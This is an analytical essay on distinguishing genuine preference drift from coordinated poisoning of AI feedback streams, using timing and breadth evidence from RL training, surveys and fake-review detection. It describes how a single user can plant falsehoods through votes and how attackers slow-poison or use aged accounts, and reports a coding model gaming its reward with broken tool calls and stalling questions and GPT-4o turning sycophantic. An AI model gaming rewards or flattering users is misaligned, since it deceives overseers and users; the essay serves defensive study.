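# Telling preference drift from coordinated feedback attacks by their timing

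## Feedback streams, preference drift and poisoning

Many AI developers train new versions of their models on feedback from users. For example, a chat assistant shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and a code editor records whether a programmer keeps a suggested line. A feedback stream is the time-ordered record of these votes, ratings or choices, each with a timestamp and the account it came from.

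A feedback stream can change because of preference drift or poisoning. Preference drift is a real shift in what people want, such as when users who once liked long, friendly answers come to prefer short ones. Poisoning is false feedback given to change what the system learns. It is a coordinated attack when it runs through several accounts under one plan. A developer wants the model to follow drift and ignore poisoning, but both appear as a change in the votes.

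Suppose an assistant receives 20,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes a week, of which 14,000 (70%) are positive. One week the positive share falls to 66%. Users may have grown tired of the assistant's style, but about 1,200 false down-votes on top of the usual traffic would produce the same share, so the percentage alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. One proposed remedy is to look at timing, on the theory that genuine change is gradual and spread across the user population, while poisoning is sudden and concentrated.

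### From a vote to a reward

Feedback usually enters training through reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

The conversion from behaviour to reward can be very simple. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a worked example in which a suggestion should appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size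 of the suggestion, but the example shows how little false feedback can reverse a marginal case. If 100 users see a suggestion and 20 accept it, the total reward is −5. Seven fake acceptances add 5.25, which makes the total positive, so training now favours showing a suggestion that only 20% of real users accept.

Chat assistants need an extra step because most messages receive no vote. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users give to roughly 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability that a reply will earn a heart, using one million examples in which hearts were over-represented at 10%. The reward model can score replies no user has seen, so a vote on one conversation influences the reward for many others. Han and colleagues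 combined this score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28% more of them, but it also picked up habits such as closing with "Bye! Sending Love!". The researchers describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but they left adversarial examples in the reward model's training data and relied on the safety reward to limit the damage. Because that reward penalises unsafe text, it would probably miss a falsehood that looks harmless.

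Votes are explicit signals. Implicit signals come from what people do anyway, such as keeping an edit, repeating a request or cancelling an order. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) treats behaviour as a biased signal, though earlier work found it more useful than explicit ratings. Explicit votes have biases of their own. Meta's engineers reported in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and vote at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also found that the ratio of positive to negative votes varies considerably by type of task. Overall approval can therefore change with the mix of tasks, even if no user has changed their mind. If half of the assistant's votes come from tasks with 80% approval and half from tasks with 60%, overall approval is 70%. If the mix shifts to 40/60, it falls to 68%.

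Honest votes can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, with an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The model became markedly sycophantic. In its early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. In the company's A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on different groups of users, those who tried the new version had seemed to like it. There was no attack, so a monitor that looks only for attackers would not have detected the problem.

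### Retraining every five hours

OpenAI finished that rollout on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. Some developers now retrain much faster than that. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates Composer, its coding model, from live use. Software on the user's machine turns interactions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people working with the current version, distils them into rewards and calculates an adjustment to all of the model's weights. The team checks the adjusted model for significant regressions with its test suites and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the edits that users kept in their code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

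Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data generated by the same model that the algorithm is adjusting, so old feedback loses value with every update. Jain put the time to roll out a version of Tab, the autocomplete model, and collect the next batch of data at 1.5 to 2 hours.

A given number of false votes can have more influence when a model retrains more often. If the assistant with 20,000 votes a week retrained every five hours, each batch would contain about 600 votes. An attacker who adds 250 false votes evenly over a week contributes 1.2% of the feedback, but adding them all to one batch would make them 30% of that batch. Frequent retraining also leaves less time to examine the votes before the model learns from them, and each new version changes what users see, which changes how they vote next.

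Jackson and colleagues argue that live training helps correct itself, since real users are harder to fool than a benchmark and each attempt by the model to game the reward becomes in effect a bug report. Their examples of gaming by the model are convincing. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those cases instead of penalising them. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, which Cursor caught through monitoring. But they assume that users are honest and do not address gaming by people.

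Cursor also has a slower process for turning feedback into training, in which people do more of the work. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes how the company classifies the weaknesses that votes and comments expose, and uses feedback and A/B tests to build evaluations and harder training tasks. False feedback could distort this process too, though people would have more chances to catch it.

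### What one user can plant

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harm an ordinary user can do with votes alone. The attacker can send prompts and vote on the answers, but cannot access the training data or write the model's answers. The attacker phrases prompts so that the model sometimes produces a chosen falsehood and sometimes a harmless alternative, then rewards the falsehood whenever it appears. Once the developer trains on those votes, the model becomes more likely to produce the falsehood in conversations where nobody has prompted for it.

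The experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. In one experiment, Hilel and colleagues invented an animal, the "wag", and mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. Training raised the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model preferred the false statement from 5% to 51%, or to 65% in a stronger variant of the attack. An attacker able to write directly into the training set reached 97%. With false financial headlines, 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples raised the rate from about a third to between 75% and 87%. Getting the model to prefer insecure code took many more poisoned examples. When 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned, its preference for a vulnerable pattern rose from at most 3% to 53%.

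Adding ordinary feedback weakened the attack only a little. A model trained on 1,000 poisoned examples chose the false headlines 85% of the time when the training data also included 2,000 ordinary examples, and 73% of the time when it included 10,000. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60% throughout. A check like the one Cursor runs before release, which looks for broad regressions, could therefore miss a planted claim unless one of its questions covered the subject.

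These percentages overstate what a user would meet in practice. The multiple-choice test records which of two statements the model finds more probable, which is a much weaker test than whether it states the falsehood unprompted. In the poster for the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report rates of 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the fake news when the model answered freely. The 2025 experiments also covered only one small model, one training method and a handful of targets, and commercial developers may already filter their feedback in ways they do not publish. The later version of *LLM Hypnosis* found that the effect persisted under Direct Preference Optimization, another widely used training method. Despite these limitations, the experiments show that a few hundred votes from one unprivileged user can measurably shift what a model states as fact.

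A few hundred false votes are hard to see in the totals. Adding 250 false up-votes to the assistant's ordinary week raises the positive share from 70% to 70.4%. Chance alone moves the share by about 0.3 points in a typical week, even if every vote is independent of the others. A thousand false up-votes would raise it to 71.4%, which should stand out. But an attacker who also votes down the harmless alternatives, casting 30 down-votes for every 70 up-votes, keeps the share at 70%.

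The experiments by Hilel and colleagues contain no information about timing, which the attacker controls in a live system. The researchers pooled the examples and trained on them in a single pass, so it made no difference whether the false votes had come in one afternoon or over six months.

### Three shapes of change

Researchers who study data streams already have terms for how change unfolds. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, treat each item in a stream as a draw from a probability distribution. Here, D₀ denotes the old distribution and D₁ the new one.

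In a sudden change, every item before some moment t comes from D₀ and every item from t onwards comes from D₁. In an incremental change, the stream moves from one to the other between a start t₁ and an end t₂, and item number j in that interval comes from the mixture

P(j) = (1 − α(j)) · D₀ + α(j) · D₁, where α(j) = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

The weight α of the new distribution rises linearly from 0 to 1. In a gradual change, the stream switches back and forth between D₀ and D₁, with D₀ appearing less and less often. In everyday speech and in the timing hypothesis, "gradual" covers both of these slower forms. They can be very hard to tell apart in practice. If each vote is drawn independently, with probability α of coming from D₁, any single vote follows the same formula in both cases. The two forms differ only when the stream stays with one distribution for longer, such as several days of old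 behaviour followed by several days of new.

Suppose approval of the assistant moves from 70% to 60%. A sudden change produces the whole drop between one week and the next. An incremental change over ten weeks lowers approval by one percentage point a week, so halfway through, when α is 0.5, the expected share is 65%. That share is the same whether every user has become slightly less satisfied or half of them have changed completely and the rest not at all.

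The formula also doesn't depend on whether the new votes are honest. An attacker who casts only down-votes needs a weight of one seventh to bring the share to 60%, or about 3,300 votes a week on top of the usual 20,000. By building up to that number in small steps, the attacker can produce the same ten-week line as honest users would, which is the idea behind slow poisoning.

### The timing hypothesis

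To separate valid drift from malicious drift, Korycki and Krawczyk started by assuming that valid drift should become more prevalent as the stream progresses, while attacks may be periodic and usually make up only a small portion of the incoming data. This assumption is close to the timing hypothesis, and it combines two claims that need separate evidence.

The speed claim is that genuine preferences change slowly and poisoning happens fast. Testing it requires following votes over time to see, for example, whether attacks come in bursts (short periods with far more feedback than usual), as many people expect from research on fake reviews.

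The breadth claim is that genuine change appears across the whole population of users, while poisoning is confined to a small part of it. Testing this requires comparing accounts, topics and cohorts (groups of accounts that share a property such as age, region or language). This is hardly a claim about timing, since a single week of data can show whether a shift is widespread.

Honest feedback can change quickly but broadly, or slowly but narrowly. A faulty update may annoy users everywhere overnight, while users in one country may slowly come to want a more formal tone. Korycki and Krawczyk's account of ordinary drift includes both sudden changes and local ones, which affect only part of a stream, so even on their terms neither speed nor narrowness proves malice. They also warn that poisoned items may be harder to detect when they come from multiple sources, and an attacker with many accounts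 can imitate breadth in this way. Breadth across topics may be harder to fake, because someone who wants the model to repeat one particular falsehood has to vote on answers about that subject, however many accounts take part.

### Learning from poison, ignoring users

A developer who mistakes an attack for preference drift lets the model adapt to a shift that never happened, while one who mistakes drift for an attack ignores users who have changed their minds. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that a system so robust that it treats all new data as corrupted could never adapt. They add that an attacker can deliberately slow or cancel a system's adaptation to a real change by injecting contrary data while the change is happening.

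Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the assistant's developer discards a week's votes whenever the positive share differs by more than two points from the week before. Honest drift of one point a week almost never triggers the rule. However, the rule usually lets through a thousand false up-votes, worth 1.4 points, and it discards the votes when there is a sudden but genuine ten-point fall. Tightening the limit to one point would usually stop the thousand false votes, but it would also discard about half of the weeks of honest drift.

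## How genuine preference change unfolds over time

A limit on weekly change would discard more honest votes if real opinion jumped often. Sociologists have asked the same people the same questions for years, and their results suggest that lasting changes of mind are rare, though the evidence has some important gaps. Records from commercial products are less reassuring, because a company can change its product overnight.

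### Asking the same people again

An ordinary opinion poll interviews new people each time, so it can show that a population's views have moved without showing whether anybody changed their mind. A panel study returns to the same people. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of adults in the United States. Each respondent answered three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models of how person i arrives at an answer y at time t:

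Active updating: y(i, t) = y(i, t − 1) + v(i, t)

Settled dispositions: y(i, t) = U(i) + v(i, t)

In both models, v stands for whatever newly influences a person's answer at that moment, such as a news story, a passing mood or a misread question. Under active updating, that influence stays in the answer, and the next change starts from there. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed tendency U and soon returns to it.

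The two models make different predictions about people who change their answer between the first and second interviews. If the change is lasting, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does. If the change is temporary, the first and second answers predict the third equally well. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 of 2,259 respondents changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary, about half of these respondents (129) should have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the evidence of lasting change.

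Kiley and Vaisey applied the method to 183 attitudes and behaviours and found no sign of lasting change for 75 of them. For most items, fewer than 1% of respondents made a lasting change, and no item exceeded 5%. If the assistant's users changed their preferences as rarely, and users casting 1% of the votes went from liking every answer to disliking every answer over two years, approval would fall by one percentage point in total. That is about 0.01 points a week, whereas chance alone moves approval by 0.3 points in a single week.

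Later work disputes how rare lasting change is. Lersch (2023) argued that earlier studies had relied on short panels, and used longer ones in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*. The study found strong evidence that people change persistently over their lives, but by small amounts compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 610 items from seven surveys in five countries, similarly found that change within individuals is common but explains little of the systematic variation in answers. The disagreement is therefore more about how many people change than about how much they change.

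This is good evidence that most opinions are stable, but weaker evidence that they change slowly. With two years between interviews, a respondent who changed their mind in an afternoon looks the same as one who took eighteen months. Kiley and Vaisey also point out that their method cannot detect a shock that pushes everyone in the same direction, because the statistical model absorbs the shift into a constant. Their figures for lasting change would therefore miss a sudden, honest shift across the whole population, which a feedback monitor could mistake for an attack.

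### Slow change often comes from new people

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If few adults change their minds, much of a shift like this must come from older people dying and younger people with different views replacing them.

Kiley and Vaisey's results for two more recent issues show how hard it is to distinguish individual change from generational replacement using only totals. Public opinion had shifted considerably on both gay marriage and legalising marijuana. Many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, and all six of the survey's questions about gay rights showed some lasting change. The shift on marijuana came mainly from generational replacement. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that gay rights were so prominent during those years that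 more people than usual were willing to reconsider.

The smooth, society-wide curve that the timing hypothesis treats as a sign of preference drift can therefore come from a change in who is answering. A country takes decades to replace its adults, but a chat assistant's user population can change within a week if the assistant launches in another country or drops its subscription fee.

### Three causes besides an attack

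Honest approval can shift because people change their minds, different people vote, or the same people judge something different. These invented examples show how each could lower the assistant's approval from 70% to 66%.

| Cause | What happens | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| People change their minds | Users who cast a tenth of the votes come to want shorter answers, and their approval falls from 70% to 30% | 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% |
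| Different people vote | A launch in a new country adds 5,000 votes a week, half of them positive | 16,500 ÷ 25,000 = 66% |
| People judge something different | A new version writes half of the answers, and the same users approve of 62% of those | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 62% = 66% |

Only a change of mind is preference drift as defined here. If votes shift because a launch brought in a larger audience, a developer who trains on them is adapting to that audience, which may or may not be desirable. If they shift because a weaker version was released, the sensible response is probably to fix it.

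Surveys have the same problem when a question refers to something that changes. Of all the items Kiley and Vaisey tested, confidence in the leaders of the federal government's executive branch showed the strongest signs of lasting change. Their index runs from 0.5, where a person's first and second answers predict the third equally well, to 1, where only the second answer helps predict it. The index was 0.95 for respondents interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, but 0.57 for those interviewed in 2010, 2012 and 2014. A new president took office between the 2008 and 2010 interviews, so the first group answered the same question about different leaders.

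The Great Recession probably had a comparable effect. Confidence in banks and expectations of finding a good job were also among the items with the most lasting change. Respondents could have become more pessimistic about jobs because jobs were harder to find, without any change in their values.

A thumbs-up button is an extreme case of a question whose subject changes. When users answer "Was this a good answer?", they are rating a new model after every update, and updates can come several times a day. The mix of tasks behind the votes can change too.

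### The Netflix jump of 2004

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied more than 100 million dated ratings that about 480,000 Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004 the average rating across the whole service jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6.

Koren considered three explanations. Newer customers might have been less demanding, Netflix might have become better at matching people with films, or customers might have started using the stars differently, perhaps because the site had changed the labels beside them. Newcomers could not be the only cause, because customers who had been rating films since before 2003 also showed a strong shift.

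To separate the other two explanations, Koren used a model that splits each predicted rating into two parts. The baseline captures how popular a film is and how generously a customer rates films in general, while the interaction captures how well the film suits the customer. The interaction part rose steadily from early 2004, which fits gradual improvements in Netflix's recommendations. The baseline part jumped once, which suggests that something had also changed how people used the rating scale. Koren could not identify the cause without more information about that period.

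Both parts of this change could have happened without anyone's taste in films changing. The abrupt part seems to come from customers using the star scale differently, and the gradual part from customers seeing films that suited them better. A monitor that accepted slow, widespread change as preference drift would have misclassified the gradual part too.

People's tastes drifted, but at different times and in different directions, so many of the changes would cancel out in an average. People also kept many of their old preferences. Koren's predictions were most accurate when old ratings counted as much as new ones.

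Ratings were much less steady from one day to the next. Koren measured prediction error in stars, with large misses counting more heavily. Letting each customer's generosity drift in a straight line over the years reduced the error from 0.9771 to 0.9731. Adding a separate adjustment for each customer on each day reduced it to 0.9605, an improvement about three times as large. Ratings that a customer gave on the same day tended to cluster around one value, possibly because of mood, comparison with the film they had just rated, or another member of the household using the account. One person's feedback can therefore vary from day to day even when their underlying taste is stable.

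### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users began to protest within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o on X. OpenAI brought the old model back as an option within days.

Two studies have examined the posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts and replies from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed some attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts that 6,270 accounts made under the hashtag, in all languages, from August 2025 to March 2026.

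Wu's daily counts rise and fall with OpenAI's decisions. They peaked in August, then climbed quickly after 29 January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. They reached their highest level around the retirement on 13 February and then declined gradually. Discussion also picked up at other times when OpenAI changed how the model worked.

The simplest interpretation is that these users' preferences had not changed. On 8 August they still wanted the model they had been using on 6 August, which OpenAI had replaced. It is less clear how different the replacement was. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had measured the claims behind the protest. Some of the anger may have come from losing a familiar companion, however good the new answers were.

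The posts only partly indicate what a feedback stream would have shown, because people who post under a protest hashtag are unusually motivated and neither study includes thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The number of accounts is also weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users were unhappy. Still, the case shows that sincere complaints can begin within hours of a product change and rise again months later on the day of an announcement.

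### Why honest activity comes in bursts

Honest feedback would be uneven even if companies never changed their products. The simplest model of activity over time is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. If the assistant's votes behaved this way, a weekly total averaging 20,000 would typically vary by about 140, the square root of 20,000. Real activity is often more clustered than this, partly because people influence one another and partly because their response times vary greatly.

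*Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, for example, discusses data on how long people take to answer messages. The delays appear to follow a power law, so most replies come quickly but a long tail arrives much later, with no single typical delay. One event can therefore produce a cluster of immediate responses followed by a trickle that lasts for weeks.

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, combined these delays with the spread of attention from person to person. They studied daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos over eight months, using this model for the rate of views at time t:

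λ(t) = V(t) + Σ μᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

V(t) is the rate of views that come from outside the sharing process, for example because YouTube features the video. The sum adds the effect of every earlier view. The person who watched at time tᵢ prompts μᵢ further views on average, and φ describes how those views are spread over time. Crane and Sornette assumed that φ declines in proportion to 1/t^(1+θ), and they estimated θ, which is between 0 and 1, from the data.

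The average value of μ largely determines how big a burst becomes. If each view prompts 0.5 further views on average, 100 outside views eventually lead to a total of 200 views, including the original 100. If each view prompts 0.9, the total is 1,000. A small honest trigger can therefore cause a large burst when people are inclined to pass something on.

About 90% of the videos had little activity or fitted a random process. The remaining 500,000 or so had bursts, which Crane and Sornette sorted by the share of a video's views that fell on its busiest day. The groups differed in how quickly activity faded after the peak. The last column below compares activity ten days after the peak with activity one day after it, using the most common rate of decline in each group.

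| Origin of the burst | Before the peak | Decline after the peak | Level at day 10 compared with day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger, little sharing | Very little growth | 1/t^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside trigger, much sharing | Very little growth | 1/t^0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | Significant growth | 1/t^0.2 | 63% |

The theory predicts exponents of 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ for these groups, and a single value of θ, about 0.4, fits all three. This supports the model fairly strongly, because Crane and Sornette did not need a separate adjustment for each group. Web searches illustrate the shapes. Searches for "tsunami" jumped immediately after the Asian tsunami of 26 December 2004, whereas searches for a Harry Potter film grew before its release and declined at a similar pace afterwards.

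The shape of a burst can thus suggest whether an outside trigger started it and whether people passed it on, but not why the trigger occurred. Crane and Sornette labelled the fast-fading videos "junk" and gave "spam, chance, etc" as possible reasons for their bursts. A front-page recommendation that interested no one could leave the same curve as a batch of fake views. Sudden starts can also be innocent. In an experiment described in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, downloads of a researcher's papers jumped from slightly less than one a day to several tens a day after a press interview was published, then declined slowly.

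Many real bursts have both outside and internal causes, which Roehner, Sornette and Andersen (2004), in *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*, describe as "intimately entangled" most of the time. The rate of decline also becomes clear only some days after the peak, by which time an assistant that retrains every five hours would already have learned from the votes.

Users generally cannot see each other's thumbs-down votes, so one vote cannot directly encourage another, as a YouTube view can. However, a hashtag or a shared screenshot of a bad answer can encourage many votes. If the assistant's votes arrived in groups of ten and everyone in a group voted the same way, the weekly total would typically vary by about 450 instead of 140, and approval by about 1 point instead of 0.3. A developer who assumed the votes were independent would find many weeks suspicious even if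 all the votes were honest.

### Sincere campaigns

People who share a preference sometimes organise to express it. They may agree on a hashtag, circulate a petition or ask each other to leave feedback on the same day. Such coordination isn't an attack in the sense used here, because participants are reporting what they really want.

The GPT-4o protest was openly organised. Of the 57,419 posts Wu found clear enough to classify, 6,262 (11%) were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions and keeping the issue visible. Participation was uneven. Of the 381 accounts in Lai's sample, 208 posted only once, while the ten most active wrote 416 posts, or 28.1% of the total. One account posted 79 times. Of the 598 replies, 231 went to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

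Many people also expect fake reviews to come as a burst of activity from a small group of accounts, directed at one target, so under the timing hypothesis the protest would look like an attack. Neither study verified who was behind the accounts, and Lai deliberately kept posts from organisations and automated accounts, so some participants may not have been genuine. But many posts describe personal experiences with the model in detail. Wu also notes that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to move to a new model.

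Even sincere campaigns can mislead about how many people agree with them. If Lai's 1,482 posts had instead been thumbs-down votes, added to the assistant's votes from an ordinary week, approval would have fallen from 70% to 65.2%. If each of the 381 accounts had voted only once, it would have fallen to 68.7%. The preference would be equally real either way, but the larger fall would mostly reflect how often the keenest participants voted.

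A sincere protest vote can also misjudge the answer it is attached to. Wu used a language model to classify people's reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 29% argued that removing it violated users' rights or lacked legitimacy. Someone angry about the removal might give a thumbs-down to a good answer from GPT-5. They would be honestly expressing their opinion of OpenAI, but a reward model trained on the vote would learn that the answer was bad. The boundary between protest and poisoning is blurry here because the user adds a wrong label to the training data without meaning to deceive anyone.

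Discarding such votes has a downside too. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the protest. A filter that automatically removed sudden complaints from a few accounts could have hidden the problem while it was still easy to fix.

### Few measurements of language-model feedback

Political attitudes and film ratings are only stand-ins for what people want from an assistant. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to track how the same people judge language-model answers over several months. The research on #keep4o is close in subject, but it measures what people posted after a model disappeared, not how they judged the same answers before and after.

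Researchers who build systems to track changing preferences sometimes simulate the change. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, developed an agent that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences and corrects it when the user objects. They tested it on simulated physical tasks and online shopping, and represented drift by switching the simulated user to a different persona. In one illustration, an agent learns that a user who used to like Coke now prefers Sprite.

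The mathematical analysis also assumes abrupt change, with a user's preferences staying constant except for at most K switches. If instructions are otherwise clear, an agent that corrects its memory after the first mistake following each switch makes at most about K mistakes. An agent that never uses feedback after acting can keep making mistakes for as long as it operates. This supports learning quickly from corrections, but the experiments do not measure how often or how quickly real users change their minds.

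Liang and colleagues therefore assume that preferences change suddenly, while the timing hypothesis assumes that they change gradually. Testing either assumption for a chat assistant would require having the same people rate the same answers at regular intervals. Then a shift in ratings could not come from new raters or a new model, and the dates of the ratings would show how long the shift took.

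## How coordinated attacks unfold over time

Another part of the speed claim is that poisoning arrives suddenly. Most of the evidence for this comes from fake reviews of shops, apps and restaurants. Fake reviews resemble false votes, since both carry a rating, a date and an account, and both are meant to shift a total. But researchers can rarely confirm which reviews are fake, so every finding depends partly on how they chose which reviews to treat as fake.

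### Fake reviews that arrive together

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Review Spam Detection Via Temporal Pattern Discovery*, studied reviews of online stores, where more than 90% of reviewers had written only one review. Such reviewers have no history to examine, so Xie and colleagues tracked each store's reviews in aggregate over time. They observed that genuine reviewers arrive at a stable rate, unrelated to the ratings they give. An attack usually brings a burst of reviews that push the rating one way, so arrivals and ratings move together. Their algorithm searches for time windows in which the number of reviews, the average rating and the share of one-time reviewers all change at once.

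The same test would work on the assistant in simple cases. If ordinary users cast 3,000 extra votes in a week, the total rises to 23,000 and approval stays at 70%. If all 3,000 are false up-votes, approval rises to 73.9%. But the test would also flag a bad update that made users vote more often and less favourably.

Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) acknowledged in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* that a product may receive a burst of reviews because of an attack or because a television advert has made it popular. They hypothesised that the reviewers within any one burst are mostly of the same kind, either spammers or genuine customers.

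They tested it on 210,761 Amazon reviews of software. They divided each product's history into two-week periods, drew a smooth curve through the review counts and marked a burst wherever the curve peaked in a period with more reviews than the product's average. This produced 10,251 bursts. They then linked reviewers who had appeared in the same burst and treated a reviewer as more suspicious if the reviewers linked to them were suspicious. Each reviewer's own behaviour also counted, including unusual ratings, repetitive text and the share of their reviews that fell in bursts.

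The method was designed to find spammers in bursts, but it labelled more of this network's 4,465 reviewers as genuine (794) than as spammers (508), and left the rest as mixed.

Two checks support the labels. Three employees of a shopping site examined 50 reviewers from each group, and on average they judged 38 of the supposed spammers and one of the supposed genuine reviewers to be spammers. Fei and colleagues also trained a text classifier to tell the two groups' burst reviews apart. The original method had not used individual words as evidence, but the classifier was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the groups evidently write differently. The judges' agreement is weaker evidence about timing, because they had been told that unusual posting activity was a sign of spam.

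### Repeated campaigns and a television episode

In *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals*, Ye, Kumar and Akoglu (2016) tracked nine signals for each product, including ratings, review counts, the share of new accounts, the variety of ratings and the regularity of the gaps between reviews. When the signal chosen as the lead changes abruptly, the system checks whether the others changed at around the same time.

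Ye and colleagues applied the method to 1.1 million reviews from an app marketplace and 3.3 million from Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. Neither dataset had labels for fake reviews, so they inspected the most suspicious products by hand. Their results are therefore a set of cases and cannot show how common each pattern is.

In one case, a gaming app's average rating had fallen from 4 stars to below 3. Waves of 4- and 5-star reviews then arrived in weeks 168, 175, 182 and 189, mostly from accounts that never reviewed anything else. The reviewers repeated each other's phrases, which makes a paid campaign more likely. Regular waves can also occur when an app asks for ratings after each scheduled update, and many of the new reviews did praise an update. The four bursts spanned 22 weeks.

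With the count of positive reviews as its lead signal, the method caught all four waves, but with the average rating it caught only two. A product's lifetime average becomes harder to move as reviews accumulate. To raise the average of a product with n genuine reviews by half a star, an attacker needs at least n/7 fake reviews if the product starts at one star, the easiest case, and at least n/3 if it starts at three.

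Other campaigns were better disguised. About 80 reviews of a hair product arrived in one week, mostly with 3 or 4 stars and from accounts that had reviewed before. These accounts also gave similar ratings to other hair products in the same period. Another group of accounts left 125 five-star reviews for a book, mainly over two days. Almost all of these accounts also reviewed a second book by the same author, in nearly the same order.

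The method also flagged an app that makes the sound of a whip. The sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* featured the app on 8 March 2012, and reviews surged from the next day. Average ratings and the number of positive reviews rose, as they would in a promotional campaign, though negative reviews rose a little too. The signals showed only that something unusual had happened, and Ye and colleagues could explain the burst because they knew about the episode.

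### Two posting speeds

A burst in a product's review count can come from many people writing one review each or from a few people writing many. Li, Fei and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, examined how quickly individual accounts posted reviews. Dianping, a Chinese review site, gave them 2.8 million reviews of popular Shanghai restaurants from November 2011 to April 2014, each labeled by whether the site's commercial filter had judged it fake.

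The gaps between one user's successive reviews clustered around two values, about 12 minutes and about 24 days. People wrote several reviews in quick succession and then stopped for weeks. Both spammers and genuine reviewers did this, the genuine reviewers perhaps during holidays or sales promotions. On average, genuine reviewers' gaps were two to three times as long as spammers' gaps in both the busy and the quiet periods.

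Li and colleagues built a detector from this difference. It assumes that each user switches between an active and an inactive state, and that the gap Δ before the next review follows an exponential distribution:

f(Δ) = λe^(−λΔ)

The average gap is 1/λ, where the rate λ depends on the user's state and on whether the user is a spammer. The model learns these rates, and how often each kind of user switches state, from labelled accounts. For a new account, it determines which kind of user better explains the whole sequence of gaps.

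Suppose active spammers wait 5 minutes between reviews on average and active genuine users wait 15. Ignoring changes of state, a 4-minute gap is about 1.8 times as likely to come from a spammer, and five such gaps in a row are about 17 times as likely. But a spammer who waits 15 minutes each time will look more like a genuine user. On Dianping's data, this detector outperformed several that used text and other behaviour, even though it used only the times of reviews.

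More than 40% of the spammers in the dataset used "raised" accounts, which behave normally for a while to build a reputation and then post fake reviews aggressively. Businesses paid about four times as much for reviews from these accounts. The detector caught 85% of them, but it needed the aggressive phase to detect them. A developer who trusts an assistant's older user accounts more than its new ones would face the same tactic.

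Li and colleagues also searched for accounts that were active at the same time. They linked two users each time both reviewed the same restaurant within three days while in the active state, and then grouped accounts with many links. Giving every user the label that most of their group had was correct for 83% to 88% of users, depending on the grouping method. Linking users who had reviewed the same restaurants, regardless of timing, gave 69% to 72%. Shared timing therefore helped separate spammers from everyone else, although no one knew which spammers had worked together.

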